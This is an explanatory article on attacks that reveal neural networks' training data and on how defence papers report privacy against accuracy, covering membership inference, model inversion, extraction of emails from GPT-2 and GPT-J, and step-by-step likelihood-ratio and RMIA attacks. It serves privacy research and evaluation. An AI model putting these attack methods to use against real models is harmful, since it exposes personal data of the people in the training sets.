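# Measuring the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Defences for Neural Network Training Data

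## What does a model reveal about its training data, and what does protecting it cost?

A neural network learns a task from examples. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers fit the examples, and the finished network, or model, then handles new inputs. The examples are often personal, such as hospital records, photographs of faces or emails. An outsider with access to the model can sometimes recover them, even though the weights do not store them as a database would. A defence is any change to the data, training or outputs of a model meant to reduce what it reveals about its training data. Most defences also make the model worse at its task. The privacy-utility trade-off is the relation between how much a model leaks and how well it does its task as a defence grows stronger. To measure it, researchers attack the defended model and compare the attack's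 success with the loss in performance.

### Why training records stand out

Much of this research uses classifiers, models that sort an input into one of several classes by giving each class a probability. Training needs a score for how wrong an answer is, and that score is the loss. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class:

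loss = −ln p(correct class)

A model's loss is near zero when it confidently gives the correct answer. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, and performance on other inputs improves only to the extent that they resemble those examples.

In a hypothetical example, two models are trained identically, except that only the first model's training set includes a particular chest X-ray labelled "pneumonia". Given that X-ray, the first model assigns "pneumonia" a probability of 0.98, a loss of 0.02. The second model's prediction depends on what it learned from similar cases, and it assigns a probability of 0.55, a loss of 0.60. The X-ray is called a member of the first model's training set and a non-member of the second's. An outsider who submits the X-ray to a model and observes a loss of 0.02 has some evidence that the model was trained on it.

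The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on other data, and a model with a large gap is overfitted. The gap can be large in practice. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The model's average loss was 0.0054 on the training pictures and 1.6833 on pictures outside the training set, and its accuracy was 99.98% and 62.34% respectively.

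Averages hide a good deal of variation between records. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. They then compared the losses on individual pictures between models trained with them and models trained without them. For some pictures, the two sets of losses were well separated. Others were so easy to classify that the loss was low even in models trained without them, so a low loss is evidence of membership but doesn't prove it.

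### Three kinds of leak

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks on machine learning, groups together three attacks that reveal information about a model's training data: membership inference, model inversion and training-data extraction. The first two are easy to confuse because papers abbreviate both as "MIA".

Membership inference is an attack in which someone who already has a record guesses whether it was in a model's training set. In the simplest version, the attacker submits the record to the model and guesses "member" if the loss is below some threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) shows why membership can be sensitive with the example of a model trained on the clinical records of people with a particular disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in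 the training set learns that the patient has the disease. The paper also tests membership inference on a model that Google's commercial training service had built from Texas hospital records. About 66% of the records that the attack identified as members were in the training set, compared with 50% for random guessing.

How much an outsider learns from knowing that a record was in the training data, known as its membership, depends on the dataset. Knowing that a photograph was among millions from the public web harms hardly anyone. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, accept that revealing membership is not in itself a serious breach in most settings, and that auditors use it as a stand-in for worse leaks because it is simple to define and fairly easy to measure. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*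 (2024) treats membership inference as the most general form of leakage and the recovery of whole records as a stronger attack.

Overfitting explains much of the success of membership inference, but not all of it. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) proves that, for classifiers, an attack that guesses "member" whenever the model classifies a record correctly has an advantage over random guessing exactly equal to the generalisation gap. However, Shokri's group compared models that Google's and Amazon's services had built from the same shopping records. The gap between training and test accuracy was about 50 percentage points for one Amazon model and about 34 for the Google model, yet their attack was more precise against Google's (a median of 94% across classes, against 84%). *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) points to evidence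 that even models that are not overfitted leak information about a small subset of their training records.

Model inversion is an attack that reconstructs recognisable features of a training class. In a face-recognition model each class is a person, so an attacker who has only a name or a class number can produce a picture of that person's face. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, describe the usual method as a search. The attacker starts with a candidate image, reads the model's response, and alters the image step by step so that the model assigns it more strongly to the target person. An unconstrained search tends to produce meaningless patterns that happen to score well, so attackers restrict it to natural-looking images, often using a second network trained on public photographs of faces. The result is typically a representative likeness of the person, not a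 copy of any one training picture. Attackers also target medical image classifiers, where the reconstruction may expose what distinguishes a class of patients.

Training-data extraction means getting a generative model to output text or images from its training set. The attacker may not need to know anything about the victim beforehand. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to generate large amounts of text, then picked out passages to which it assigned an unusually high probability compared with a second model. Of the 1,800 candidates they checked, more than 600 were word-for-word training text. One contained a person's full name, email address, phone number, fax number and physical address. GPT-2 was barely overfitted, with a training loss only about 10% below its test loss.

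Later language models leak in the same way. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights, 5,000 times with only a blank email header. The replies contained an average of 374 distinct email addresses over three runs, all from the Enron company emails in the model's training data. They had to check addresses against the training data because language models also invent plausible ones. A smaller model, GPT-Neo-1.3B, produced an average of 1,632 address-like strings per run under a different set of prompts, and only 27 of them were real Enron addresses. Addresses that appeared often in the training data were much more likely to leak. Across all the experiments, they recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times.

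### What the attacker can see

An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs, as a customer of an online service does. *LeakBoost* (2026), a paper on membership inference, counts both bare labels and confidence scores as black-box outputs, although scores carry more information. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, its internal activations for any input, and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the result. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has this access. It helps with model inversion because the attacker can use the gradients to work out how to alter the candidate image.

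Researchers have disagreed about whether access to a model's weights helps membership inference. *White-box vs Black-box* (2019) derives a best possible attack that depends on the model only through its loss, so the weights add nothing. This result assumes that training produces a particular distribution of final weights. Suri and colleagues showed that the assumption fails for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which takes finite steps on small random batches of data. Under their own, more realistic assumptions, the best attack also depends on the slope and curvature of the loss around the trained weights. An attack they built on this result outperformed leading earlier attacks, though they tested it only in simple settings. A test that uses only the model's outputs may therefore understate what someone with the weights could learn.

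### Where defences act

Defences fall into four groups, depending on when they intervene. The first group changes the data before training, by removing duplicates, obscuring sensitive details or substituting synthetic records. The second changes the training procedure so that each record affects the model less, either by discouraging overfitting or by adding noise under differential privacy, a proven limit on how much one record can change the result. The third alters the outputs, for instance by returning only the few most likely classes or by rounding the probabilities. The fourth changes the finished model, mainly through machine unlearning, which makes the model behave as if it had never been trained on chosen data.

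The attacker's access limits which of these defences can work. A filter on the outputs protects a model behind an online service, but someone who has the weights can run the model without the filter.

### Utility and the undefended baseline

Utility is a model's performance on its intended task, measured on held-out data. Held-out data are examples from the same source as the training data that are not used in training. They are necessary because a model can do almost perfectly on its training set and much worse on other examples. One CIFAR-100 classifier scored 99.98% on its training set but 62.34% on held-out data, and the second figure is its utility. For a language model, the loss on unseen text can measure utility.

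To measure the effect of a defence, evaluators compare the defended model with an undefended baseline, which is the same model trained without the defence. They measure the leakage and task performance of both. Suppose the baseline classifier reaches 62% test accuracy and a membership attack on it is correct 70% of the time. If the defended classifier reaches 58% and the same attack is correct 55% of the time, the defence has lowered test accuracy by four percentage points and the attack's accuracy by fifteen.

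### Counting hits and false accusations

A membership attack can go wrong in two ways: it can miss a member or wrongly accuse a non-member. Suppose an evaluator runs an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, with these invented results:

| | Attack guesses "member" | Attack guesses "non-member" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

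The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly labels as members, here 400 of 1,000, or 40%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. An attack that guesses at random has equal rates, because it labels the same share of both groups as members. Most attacks compute a score and compare it with a threshold, so the attacker can reduce false positives by using a stricter threshold, but will then miss more members.

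A high true-positive rate means little without the false-positive rate. The crude attack described earlier guesses "member" whenever the model is right. Against the CIFAR-100 classifier of Chen and colleagues, it would identify practically all of 1,000 members but also mislabel about 623 of 1,000 non-members as members. Its true-positive rate is the model's training accuracy and its false-positive rate is the test accuracy, so its advantage equals the generalisation gap.

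### Why leakage and utility belong together

A classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same answer, fixed before training, has perfect privacy but little use. Its outputs are identical for members and non-members of the training set, so every membership attack does no better than chance, and there is no face or text to recover. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of equal size, it would be right 1% of the time. Low leakage could therefore come from a good defence or from a model like this one, and only the utility figure distinguishes them. Utility is also uninformative alone, since an accurate model may leak a great deal or very little.

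A model can be accurate and leak little even without a defence. When Shokri and colleagues used Google's service to train a model that sorted shoppers into two classes, its test accuracy was 98.4% and the attack's precision was 50.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the same kind of data and 100 classes, test accuracy fell to 65.9% and the attack's precision rose to 93.5%. Measures against overfitting can improve accuracy and reduce leakage, and Shokri and colleagues noted that the aims of machine learning and privacy research coincide here.

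Protecting privacy can still reduce accuracy, because some rare examples help a model through being memorised. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) defines the memorisation of a training example as the probability that a model labels it correctly after training with it, minus the probability that it does so after training without it. An ordinary picture of a cat scores near zero, because the model can learn to label it from other cat pictures. An unusual one may score close to one. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4%, compared with about 2.6% for removing a random set of the same size.

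The difference is modest, but Feldman and Zhang also found 1,298 test pictures for which the chance of a correct answer depended strongly on one memorised training picture, usually a similar-looking one. A defence that weakens the influence of single records would probably reduce accuracy on such cases first.

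## How do papers report privacy and accuracy together?

Most papers on defences print a table with a row for the undefended baseline, rows for the defended models, and columns for task accuracy and the success of one or more attacks. Some papers plot accuracy against attack success as points or curves, and some combine the two into a single score. The same measurements can favour different defences depending on the format.

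### A typical table

Khalil and colleagues compared differential privacy with four common ways of limiting overfitting:

- Early stopping ends training before the model fits its training data too closely.
- L2 regularisation penalises large weights, with a strength λ.
- Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. The experiments always paired it with L2 regularisation.
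- Label smoothing trains the model towards softened targets, for instance 90% for the correct class instead of 100%.

The differential privacy experiments used DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise. The parameter ε limits how much one record can influence the trained model, and a smaller ε makes the limit stricter.

The comparison uses Purchase100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, and CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy and the attacker's advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate at the attacker's best threshold, so random guessing scores 0%.

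| Defence | Purchase100 accuracy (%) | Purchase100 advantage (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 advantage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.54 | 13.86 | 87.91 | 22.07 |
| Early stopping | 89.58 | 10.40 | 87.93 | 21.96 |
| L2, λ = 0.0005 | 89.34 | 7.26 | 91.46 | 19.13 |
| L2, λ = 0.001 | 88.37 | 4.87 | 89.61 | 20.52 |
| L2, λ = 0.005 | 76.16 | 1.73 | 59.71 | 0.82 |
| L2 and 25% dropout | 87.14 | 3.70 | 91.78 | 15.44 |
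| L2 and 50% dropout | 84.45 | 2.46 | 84.89 | 7.52 |
| Label smoothing | 88.52 | 16.43 | 86.47 | 37.04 |
| DP-SGD (ε = 2.38 and 4.95) | 61.21 | 0.70 | 59.55 | 0.53 |

On Purchase100, DP-SGD removed nearly all of the attacker's advantage but lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points. L2 regularisation with 25% dropout cut the advantage to 3.70% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Label smoothing made both models leak more, though it slightly improved accuracy on Purchase100. The table has only one DP-SGD setting per dataset, and a better-tuned one might lose less accuracy.

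### When one defence dominates another

One defence dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and leakage, and better on at least one of them. Someone who cares only about those two numbers has no reason to choose the dominated defence. On Purchase100, early stopping dominates both the undefended model and label smoothing, because it is more accurate than either and leaks less. L2 at λ = 0.001 is 1.2 points more accurate than L2 with 25% dropout but gives the attacker 1.2 points more advantage, so neither dominates the other. The choice between them depends on how much accuracy someone is willing to give up to reduce leakage.

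The Pareto front consists of the options that no other option dominates. On Purchase100 it contains seven of the nine rows, all except the undefended model and label smoothing. Being on the front is a weak recommendation, since even a model with 61% accuracy can be there if it leaks the least. On CIFAR-10 the front has only four rows: the two dropout settings, the strongest L2 setting and DP-SGD.

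Some papers use these terms loosely. *TIER* (2026), which proposes a defence for models that publish explanations of their predictions, describes its results as "Pareto-dominant" because accuracy stays near the baseline and attacks do no better than guessing. To dominate the undefended model, a defence must at least match its accuracy, not just come close. The paper also leaves a rival defence, MemGuard, out of its accuracy comparison, on the grounds that MemGuard alters only the model's outputs and preserves its classification performance. That means no defence that loses even a little accuracy can dominate MemGuard.

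*FedPix* (2026) presents a method for several parties to train a model together without pooling their data. It places 12 configurations in the "Pareto-optimal region" for CIFAR-10, with task accuracy from 37% to 65% and membership attack accuracy from 49% to 58%. However, dominance is defined between individual configurations, and one configuration within these ranges can dominate another. The paper cautions that attack accuracy near chance applies only to the one attack it ran and is not a general guarantee of privacy.

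### Curves and matched points

Most defences have an adjustable strength, and a row in a table shows only one setting. To draw a curve, an evaluator trains or adjusts the model at several strengths and plots accuracy against attack success for each. *Defending Membership Inference Attacks via Privacy-aware Sparsity Tuning* (2024) does this for PAST, a defence that penalises the weights that contribute most to the difference in loss between members and non-members. Test accuracy is on the horizontal axis and the attacker's advantage is on the vertical axis. Each defence has its own curve, and a dotted line marks the undefended model.

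If one defence's curve lies below another's everywhere, it is the better defence at every accuracy that both can reach. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on the accuracy required. Suppose that at 90% task accuracy an attack is right 60% of the time against defence A and 65% against defence B, while at 80% task accuracy it is right 56% of the time against A and 52% against B. A user who needs 90% accuracy should choose A, and one who can accept 80% should choose B. A table with one row for each defence could favour either, depending on which settings it reports.

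Leaving results out of a plot can hide a point where two defences' curves cross. *MIST* (2023) plots test accuracy against the success of the strongest attack it ran, but omits some results where accuracy fell by more than five points, to make the comparison clearer. Such a plot could leave out a rival defence that does better only at high strength.

Readers can compare attack success at the same accuracy by drawing a vertical line through the curves. On CIFAR-100, PAST and label smoothing both reached a test accuracy of just under 50%, but a loss-based attack had an advantage of 33.8% against PAST and 51.2% against label smoothing.

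Matching accuracy also controls for a confounding factor in model inversion. Less accurate models tend to be harder to attack, so a fall in attack success may mean only that the defence made the model worse. *Model Inversion Robustness* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2024) examines this for TL-DMI, a defence that first trains the whole model on public data and then updates only its later layers on the private data. The paper compares models of similar accuracy by attacking versions saved at different points in training. In one face-recognition test, at about 91% task accuracy, the attack succeeded 91.7% of the time against the undefended model, which had all 11.7 million weights updated on the private data, and 22.36% of the time when only 8.9 million were updated. The fully trained undefended model had 94.22% accuracy and 88.46% attack success, so stopping its training early would have lowered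 accuracy by about three points without improving privacy in this case.

On a plot of privacy against accuracy, results on the same horizontal line have equal privacy, so their accuracy can be compared directly. *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defends a face-recognition model with MIDRE, which blanks out a square in every training picture. The paper compares a square that moves each time the model sees the picture with one that stays in the same place. With half of each picture blank, attack success was similar, at 15.98% for the moving square and 14.86% for the fixed one, but task accuracy was about seven points higher with the moving square (93.77% versus 86.69%).

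With differential privacy, evaluators can compare accuracy at the same ε. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) plots accuracy against ε, and in a test on CIFAR-100 it retunes the training settings at each ε so that every point shows the best accuracy found. The paper proves that the curve is S-shaped for one form of private logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, and argues that the shape is general. On such a curve, a stricter ε lowers accuracy only slightly near either end but a lot in the middle. These curves aren't directly comparable with the others because their horizontal axis shows a proven limit on leakage rather than the success of an attack.

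### Dividing one change by the other

Papers on model inversion often summarise the trade-off as a ratio, Δ. Ho and colleagues define it as the drop in attack accuracy divided by the drop in task accuracy, and Tran and colleagues give the same definition as a formula:

Δ = (attack accuracy without defence − attack accuracy with defence) / (task accuracy without defence − task accuracy with defence)

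In model inversion, attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a separate evaluation model assigns to the targeted person. In the face-recognition test above, TL-DMI lowered attack accuracy by 66.10 points and task accuracy by 3.10 points, so the ratio of the two, Δ, was 21.3. An older defence, BiDO, had a Δ of 4.1. A higher Δ is supposed to mean a better trade-off.

The ratio is easy to calculate from the results in Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. They attacked defended versions of ResNet-152, an image classifier, trained on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities. The defence BiDO limits how much the model's internal representations depend on the input, and the defence MID penalises an estimate of how much information those representations carry about the input. The figures below come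 from a standard attack with fixed settings; adjusted attacks recovered more from all five models.

| Defence | Task accuracy | Attack accuracy | Fall in task accuracy | Fall in attack accuracy | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.943 | 0.823 | – | – | – |
| BiDO | 0.920 | 0.754 | 0.023 | 0.069 | 3.0 |
| TL-DMI | 0.891 | 0.151 | 0.052 | 0.672 | 12.9 |
| MIDRE | 0.941 | 0.456 | 0.002 | 0.367 | 183.5 |
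| MID | 0.950 | 0.391 | −0.007 | 0.432 | −61.7 |

MIDRE's Δ is 14 times TL-DMI's, although the attack succeeded three times as often against MIDRE. Its Δ is high because it is calculated by dividing by the accuracy loss, which was only 0.002. Since the paper rounds accuracies to three decimal places, the unrounded loss could be from about 0.001 to 0.003, and Δ from about 120 to 370. If the two accuracies had been equal, Δ would have been undefined.

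MID has the lowest Δ in the table, but it dominates the undefended model, BiDO and MIDRE. Its Δ is negative because task accuracy rose. A negative Δ can also indicate a bad defence. In one of Tran and colleagues' tests, a defence called negative label smoothing lowered task accuracy from 85.74% to 80.02% while attack accuracy rose from 71% to 72%, giving a Δ of −0.17. Δ is positive when task accuracy and leakage both rise. If Δ used the attacker's advantage instead of attack accuracy, label smoothing on Purchase100 would score 2.6, even though it leaks more than no defence.

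Tran and colleagues avoid the sign problem by using Δ only when accuracy falls. When accuracy rises, they print "OP" to show that the model outperforms the undefended baseline. In one case, MIDRE received this label with an accuracy of 95.47%, compared with 95.43% for the baseline. If its accuracy had been 0.04 points below the baseline instead of above it, its Δ would have been about 1,760.

Even when accuracy falls clearly, Δ gives no indication of how much leakage remains. Tran and colleagues measured MIDRE on a smaller classifier, ResNet-18, while varying how much of each picture they erased, so the ratio can be calculated at several strengths of the same defence:

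| Share of picture erased | Task accuracy (%) | Attack accuracy (%) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (undefended) | 97.69 | 87.12 | – |
| 10% | 97.91 | 79.76 | −33.5 |
| 20% | 97.64 | 66.32 | 416 |
| 30% | 97.14 | 46.30 | 74.2 |
| 40% | 96.05 | 27.75 | 36.2 |
| 50% | 93.77 | 15.98 | 18.1 |

A user who chose the setting by Δ would erase 20% of each picture, and the attack would still succeed two times in three. Erasing 40% would reduce the attack's success rate to 28% and lower accuracy by another 1.6 points, a loss many users would accept. Similarly, a weak setting of one defence can score better on Δ than a strong setting of another, even if the second defence is better at every strength.

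The ratio Δ also depends on the attack. For one MIDRE model, which had lost 5.89 points of task accuracy, Δ was 4.59, 5.29 and 0.75 under three attacks.

### Subtracting and averaging

Subtraction avoids the division by zero. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) proposes a score called MIDPUT, which is the average fall in attack accuracy over six membership attacks minus the fall in task accuracy. Its defence, DynaNoise, adds noise to the model's outputs, with more for confident predictions. On CIFAR-10 it lowered attack accuracy by an average of 0.110 and task accuracy by 0.007, for a score of about 0.103. The formula also works for MemGuard, which left task accuracy unchanged, and for RelaxLoss, which raised it slightly.

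MIDPUT gives a point of attack accuracy the same weight as a point of task accuracy, a choice that has no mathematical basis. The undefended CIFAR-10 model had an average attack accuracy of about 0.62, so a perfect defence could lower it by only about 0.12, to the level of random guessing. Any defence that lowered task accuracy by more than 12 points would have a negative score, however sensitive the data.

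Averaging over attacks can also hide the most dangerous one. DynaNoise had a higher overall score than SELENA (0.073), a defence that trains a model on the predictions of 25 sub-models. But LiRA, an attack that compares a record's loss with typical losses for members and non-members, was right 53.4% of the time against DynaNoise and 51.6% against SELENA. The paper recommends using MIDPUT to supplement Pareto plots and basing conclusions about security mainly on the results for each attack.

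Publishing those results also lets readers check the scores. The paper reports a MIDPUT of 0.0665 for HAMP, a defence that makes a model's predictions less confident, but the score calculated from the paper's accuracy and attack figures is 0.0765. The corrected score would put HAMP ahead of SELENA instead of behind it.

The PAST paper uses a different score, P1, the harmonic mean of task accuracy and one minus the attacker's advantage:

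P1 = 2 × accuracy × (1 − advantage) / (accuracy + 1 − advantage)

P1 is a harmonic mean, so it is low if either accuracy or privacy is low. The classifier that always gives the same answer would score only 0.02 on CIFAR-100, despite its perfect privacy. However, P1 is 0.72 both for a model with 90% accuracy and an advantage of 40% and for one with 60% accuracy and an advantage of 10%, though few users would consider the two equally good.

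### Repeated runs and the choice of strength

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, so two runs with identical settings produce slightly different models. Attack results vary too, because attacks often start from random points and test a limited number of records or people. Repeating the experiment shows how large these differences are, and papers usually report them as an error bar or a ± figure beside the average.

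Khalil and colleagues report single values without error bars, which makes some of their results hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10, raising λ from 0.0005 to 0.001 made the model less accurate and slightly leakier, although a still higher λ almost eliminated the leak. The worse result at 0.001 could be a real effect or chance variation between runs.

Δ needs error bars on task accuracy as well as attack success. Tran and colleagues give a ± figure for attack accuracy in several tests but none for task accuracy, where a small error matters more because it is in the denominator. If each model's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two models would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, which is larger than MIDRE's 0.2-point loss in the FaceScrub comparison. The attack figures can also be inconclusive. Negative label smoothing got its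 negative Δ from a rise in attack accuracy from 71% to 72%, but those figures had ± values of 3.31 and 2.50. The PAST paper does repeat its main CIFAR-10 test with different random seeds, and reports that P1 varied little.

Choosing a defence's strength after seeing the results introduces a bias that error bars don't show. Suppose ten settings all have a true attack accuracy of 55%, and each measurement has a standard error of one point. The lowest of the ten measurements will average about 53.5%, so reporting only that setting makes the defence look better than it is.

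The choice may also not carry over to other data. Khalil and colleagues judged that λ = 0.001 best balanced accuracy, privacy and running time on Purchase100, but on CIFAR-10 λ = 0.0005 dominates it. Even a disclosed choice determines which part of the curve readers see. For example, Smith and colleagues had models at two strengths for each dataset for Trap-MID, a defence that plants decoy patterns for the attacker to find, and kept only the more private one.

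Fixing a defence's strength in advance removes much of this freedom. Tran and colleagues used the same two settings of MIDRE in all their high-resolution tests, and the PAST paper used one setting of its main parameter when comparing datasets. If a defence needs tuning for each dataset, the evaluator can set a rule beforehand, such as choosing the setting with the lowest leakage that lowers accuracy by no more than two points. They can then apply the rule on validation data, tune every rival defence with the same search, and report results from new training runs and records that weren't used to choose the setting.

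## How is the success of a membership attack measured?

Most of the results so far measured membership leakage by attack accuracy or by the attacker's advantage. On a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, the two carry the same information, because both depend only on the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR):

accuracy = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2 = (1 + advantage) / 2

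Both are averages over all the records tested. Carlini and colleagues argue that an average is the wrong summary of a privacy risk, and most recent work instead reports the true positive rate (TPR) at a very low false positive rate (FPR).

### Two attacks with the same accuracy

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks that are both right 50.05% of the time overall. A selective attack always gives the right answer for a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else, so its accuracy is 0.001 × 100% + 0.999 × 50% = 50.05%. A uniform attack is right 50.05% of the time for every person.

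Suppose an evaluator runs the selective and uniform attacks on 100,000 members and 100,000 non-members. Each attack classifies about 50,050 people in each group correctly. The selective attack lets an attacker name 100 members without naming any non-members, whereas about half the people on any list produced with the uniform attack would be non-members, so the attacker learns almost nothing about anyone.

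The simple loss attack, which uses one fixed threshold for all records, shows the same problem on a real model. Carlini and colleagues ran it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy, and it was right 60% of the time overall. It was always right among the 1% of pictures with the highest loss, but only 48% of the time among the 1% with the lowest loss, where its guesses of "member" should be most reliable. The attack is therefore good at identifying non-members but useless for identifying members. The model fits its training pictures well, so a high loss is strong evidence of a non-member, but easy pictures have a low loss whether or not the model was trained on them.

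### The ROC curve and its low end

Each threshold gives an attack one FPR and one TPR, and the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

The AUC does not require choosing a threshold, but it averages over all of them. Half the horizontal axis of the ROC curve covers FPRs above 50%, where the attacker wrongly labels most non-members as members. The selective attack has an AUC barely above 0.5, lower than the loss attack's, even though it identifies 100 people as members with certainty.

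Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and reporting the TPR there. They re-ran earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 this way:

| Attack | Accuracy (%) | TPR at 0.1% FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 59.4 | 0.0 |
| Shokri and colleagues' attack | 59.6 | 0.3 |
| A separate loss threshold for each record | 56.3 | 1.7 |
| Confident guesses only for outliers | 53.5 | 2.2 |
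| LiRA | 63.8 | 8.4 |

In "Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles", the attacks with the lowest accuracy found the most members, apart from LiRA, the paper's own attack. A defence tested only against the first two attacks would seem to need no improvement at this false-positive rate.

The measured success also depends on the FPR chosen. At an FPR of 0.1%, the selective attack has a TPR of about 0.2%, only twice that of guessing. At an FPR of 0.001%, its TPR is still about 0.1%, a hundred times that of guessing. Carlini and colleagues advise plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make the low-FPR region visible.

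Measuring a low FPR reliably requires a large test set. An FPR of 0.1% allows only one false accusation among 1,000 non-members, so a single unusual record can change the result, while among 25,000 non-members it allows 25. The chance that an accusation is true depends on how common members are among the people an attacker might test, but the TPR and FPR do not.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, is the usual standard for strong attacks. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes it as widely regarded as the closest practical approximation to a record's true vulnerability. Instead of checking whether the loss is low, it checks whether the loss is low for that particular record. For a single record the steps are:

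1. The evaluator trains many shadow models. These imitate the target model, using similar data and the same training method, but the evaluator knows their training sets. Half of the sets contain the record and half don't.
2. The evaluator submits the record to every shadow model and converts the probability p of the correct class into a score, φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas these scores roughly follow a normal distribution.
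3. The evaluator fits one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and another to the scores from models trained without it, with mean μ_out and variance σ²_out.
4. The evaluator submits the record to the target model and calculates how likely its score is under each distribution. The ratio of the two likelihoods is Λ.
5. The attack guesses "member" if Λ is above a threshold. The evaluator sets the threshold so that only the chosen share of non-members, for instance 0.1%, exceeds it.

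In symbols, with N(φ; μ, σ²) for the height of the normal curve at φ:

Λ = N(φ_target; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ_target; μ_out, σ²_out)

Suppose an unusual X-ray has an average score of 3.9 in models trained with it and 0.2 in models trained without it, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The target model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, which is a score of 2.94. That score is about 27 times as likely if the X-ray was in the training set, so Λ is about 27. An easier X-ray has averages of 5.0 and 4.5, again with standard deviations of 1, and the target model gives its correct class a probability of 0.99, which is a score of 4.60. Its Λ is 0.93, which is slight evidence against membership. The loss attack would rank the easier X-ray as the more likely member because it has the lower loss.

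A likelihood ratio gives the highest possible TPR at any fixed FPR (the Neyman-Pearson lemma). LiRA only approximates this ratio, because it reduces the model to one score and assumes normal distributions. Carlini and colleagues measured what each part of LiRA adds on CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 0.1%. The loss attack had a TPR of 0.0%. Separate thresholds for each record raised it to 1.7%, LiRA's score to 1.9%, and the normal distributions to 5.6%. Querying the model with mirrored and shifted copies of each picture, like those it may have been trained on, raised it to 8.4%.

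Most of the computation goes into training the shadow models. One set can serve every record, provided each model is trained on a random half of the data. For CIFAR-10 the paper used 256 shadow models at about six minutes each, or roughly 26 hours if trained one after another. Training that many is not feasible for a model that takes months to train. An offline version of the attack uses only shadow models trained without the target record, so an attacker can train them before knowing whom to target. It then checks whether the target model's score is unusually high compared with theirs. Its TPR was 7.1%, against 8.4% for the online version.

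LiRA also detected leakage that the generalisation gap does not predict. For some CIFAR-10 models with identical gaps, the attack's TPR at 0.1% FPR differed by a factor of 100.

### RMIA and the number of shadow models

LiRA estimates two means and two variances for every record. With eight shadow models, each variance is estimated from about four scores. Carlini and colleagues found that with fewer than 64 models, the attack works better if it uses one variance for all records.

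Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, propose an attack called RMIA that compares the record with other records. For each record it divides the target model's probability for the correct class by the average probability from the shadow models. It then compares the record x with many records z from the wider population:

r(x) = p_target(x) / average of p_shadow(x)

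score(x) = share of records z for which r(x) / r(z) ≥ γ

The parameter γ is at least 1. Suppose the target model gives a record a probability of 0.95 and the shadow models average 0.60, so r is 1.58. If 97% of the population records have a lower r, the score at γ = 1 is 0.97, and about 3% of non-members should score that high or higher. An evaluator can therefore aim for a particular FPR.

On CIFAR-10, the advantage of RMIA over LiRA depends on how many shadow models the evaluator can afford:

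| Shadow models | LiRA AUC | RMIA AUC | LiRA TPR at 0.01% FPR (%) | RMIA TPR at 0.01% FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.532 | 0.686 | 0.48 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 0.670 | 0.710 | 1.38 | 2.91 |
| 254 | 0.720 | 0.723 | 3.39 | 4.31 |

With four models, RMIA did better than LiRA, even though RMIA ran offline and LiRA ran online. With 254 models, their AUCs are nearly equal. RMIA's TPR is still 0.92 percentage points higher, while the standard deviation across target models is 0.86 points for LiRA and 0.47 for RMIA.

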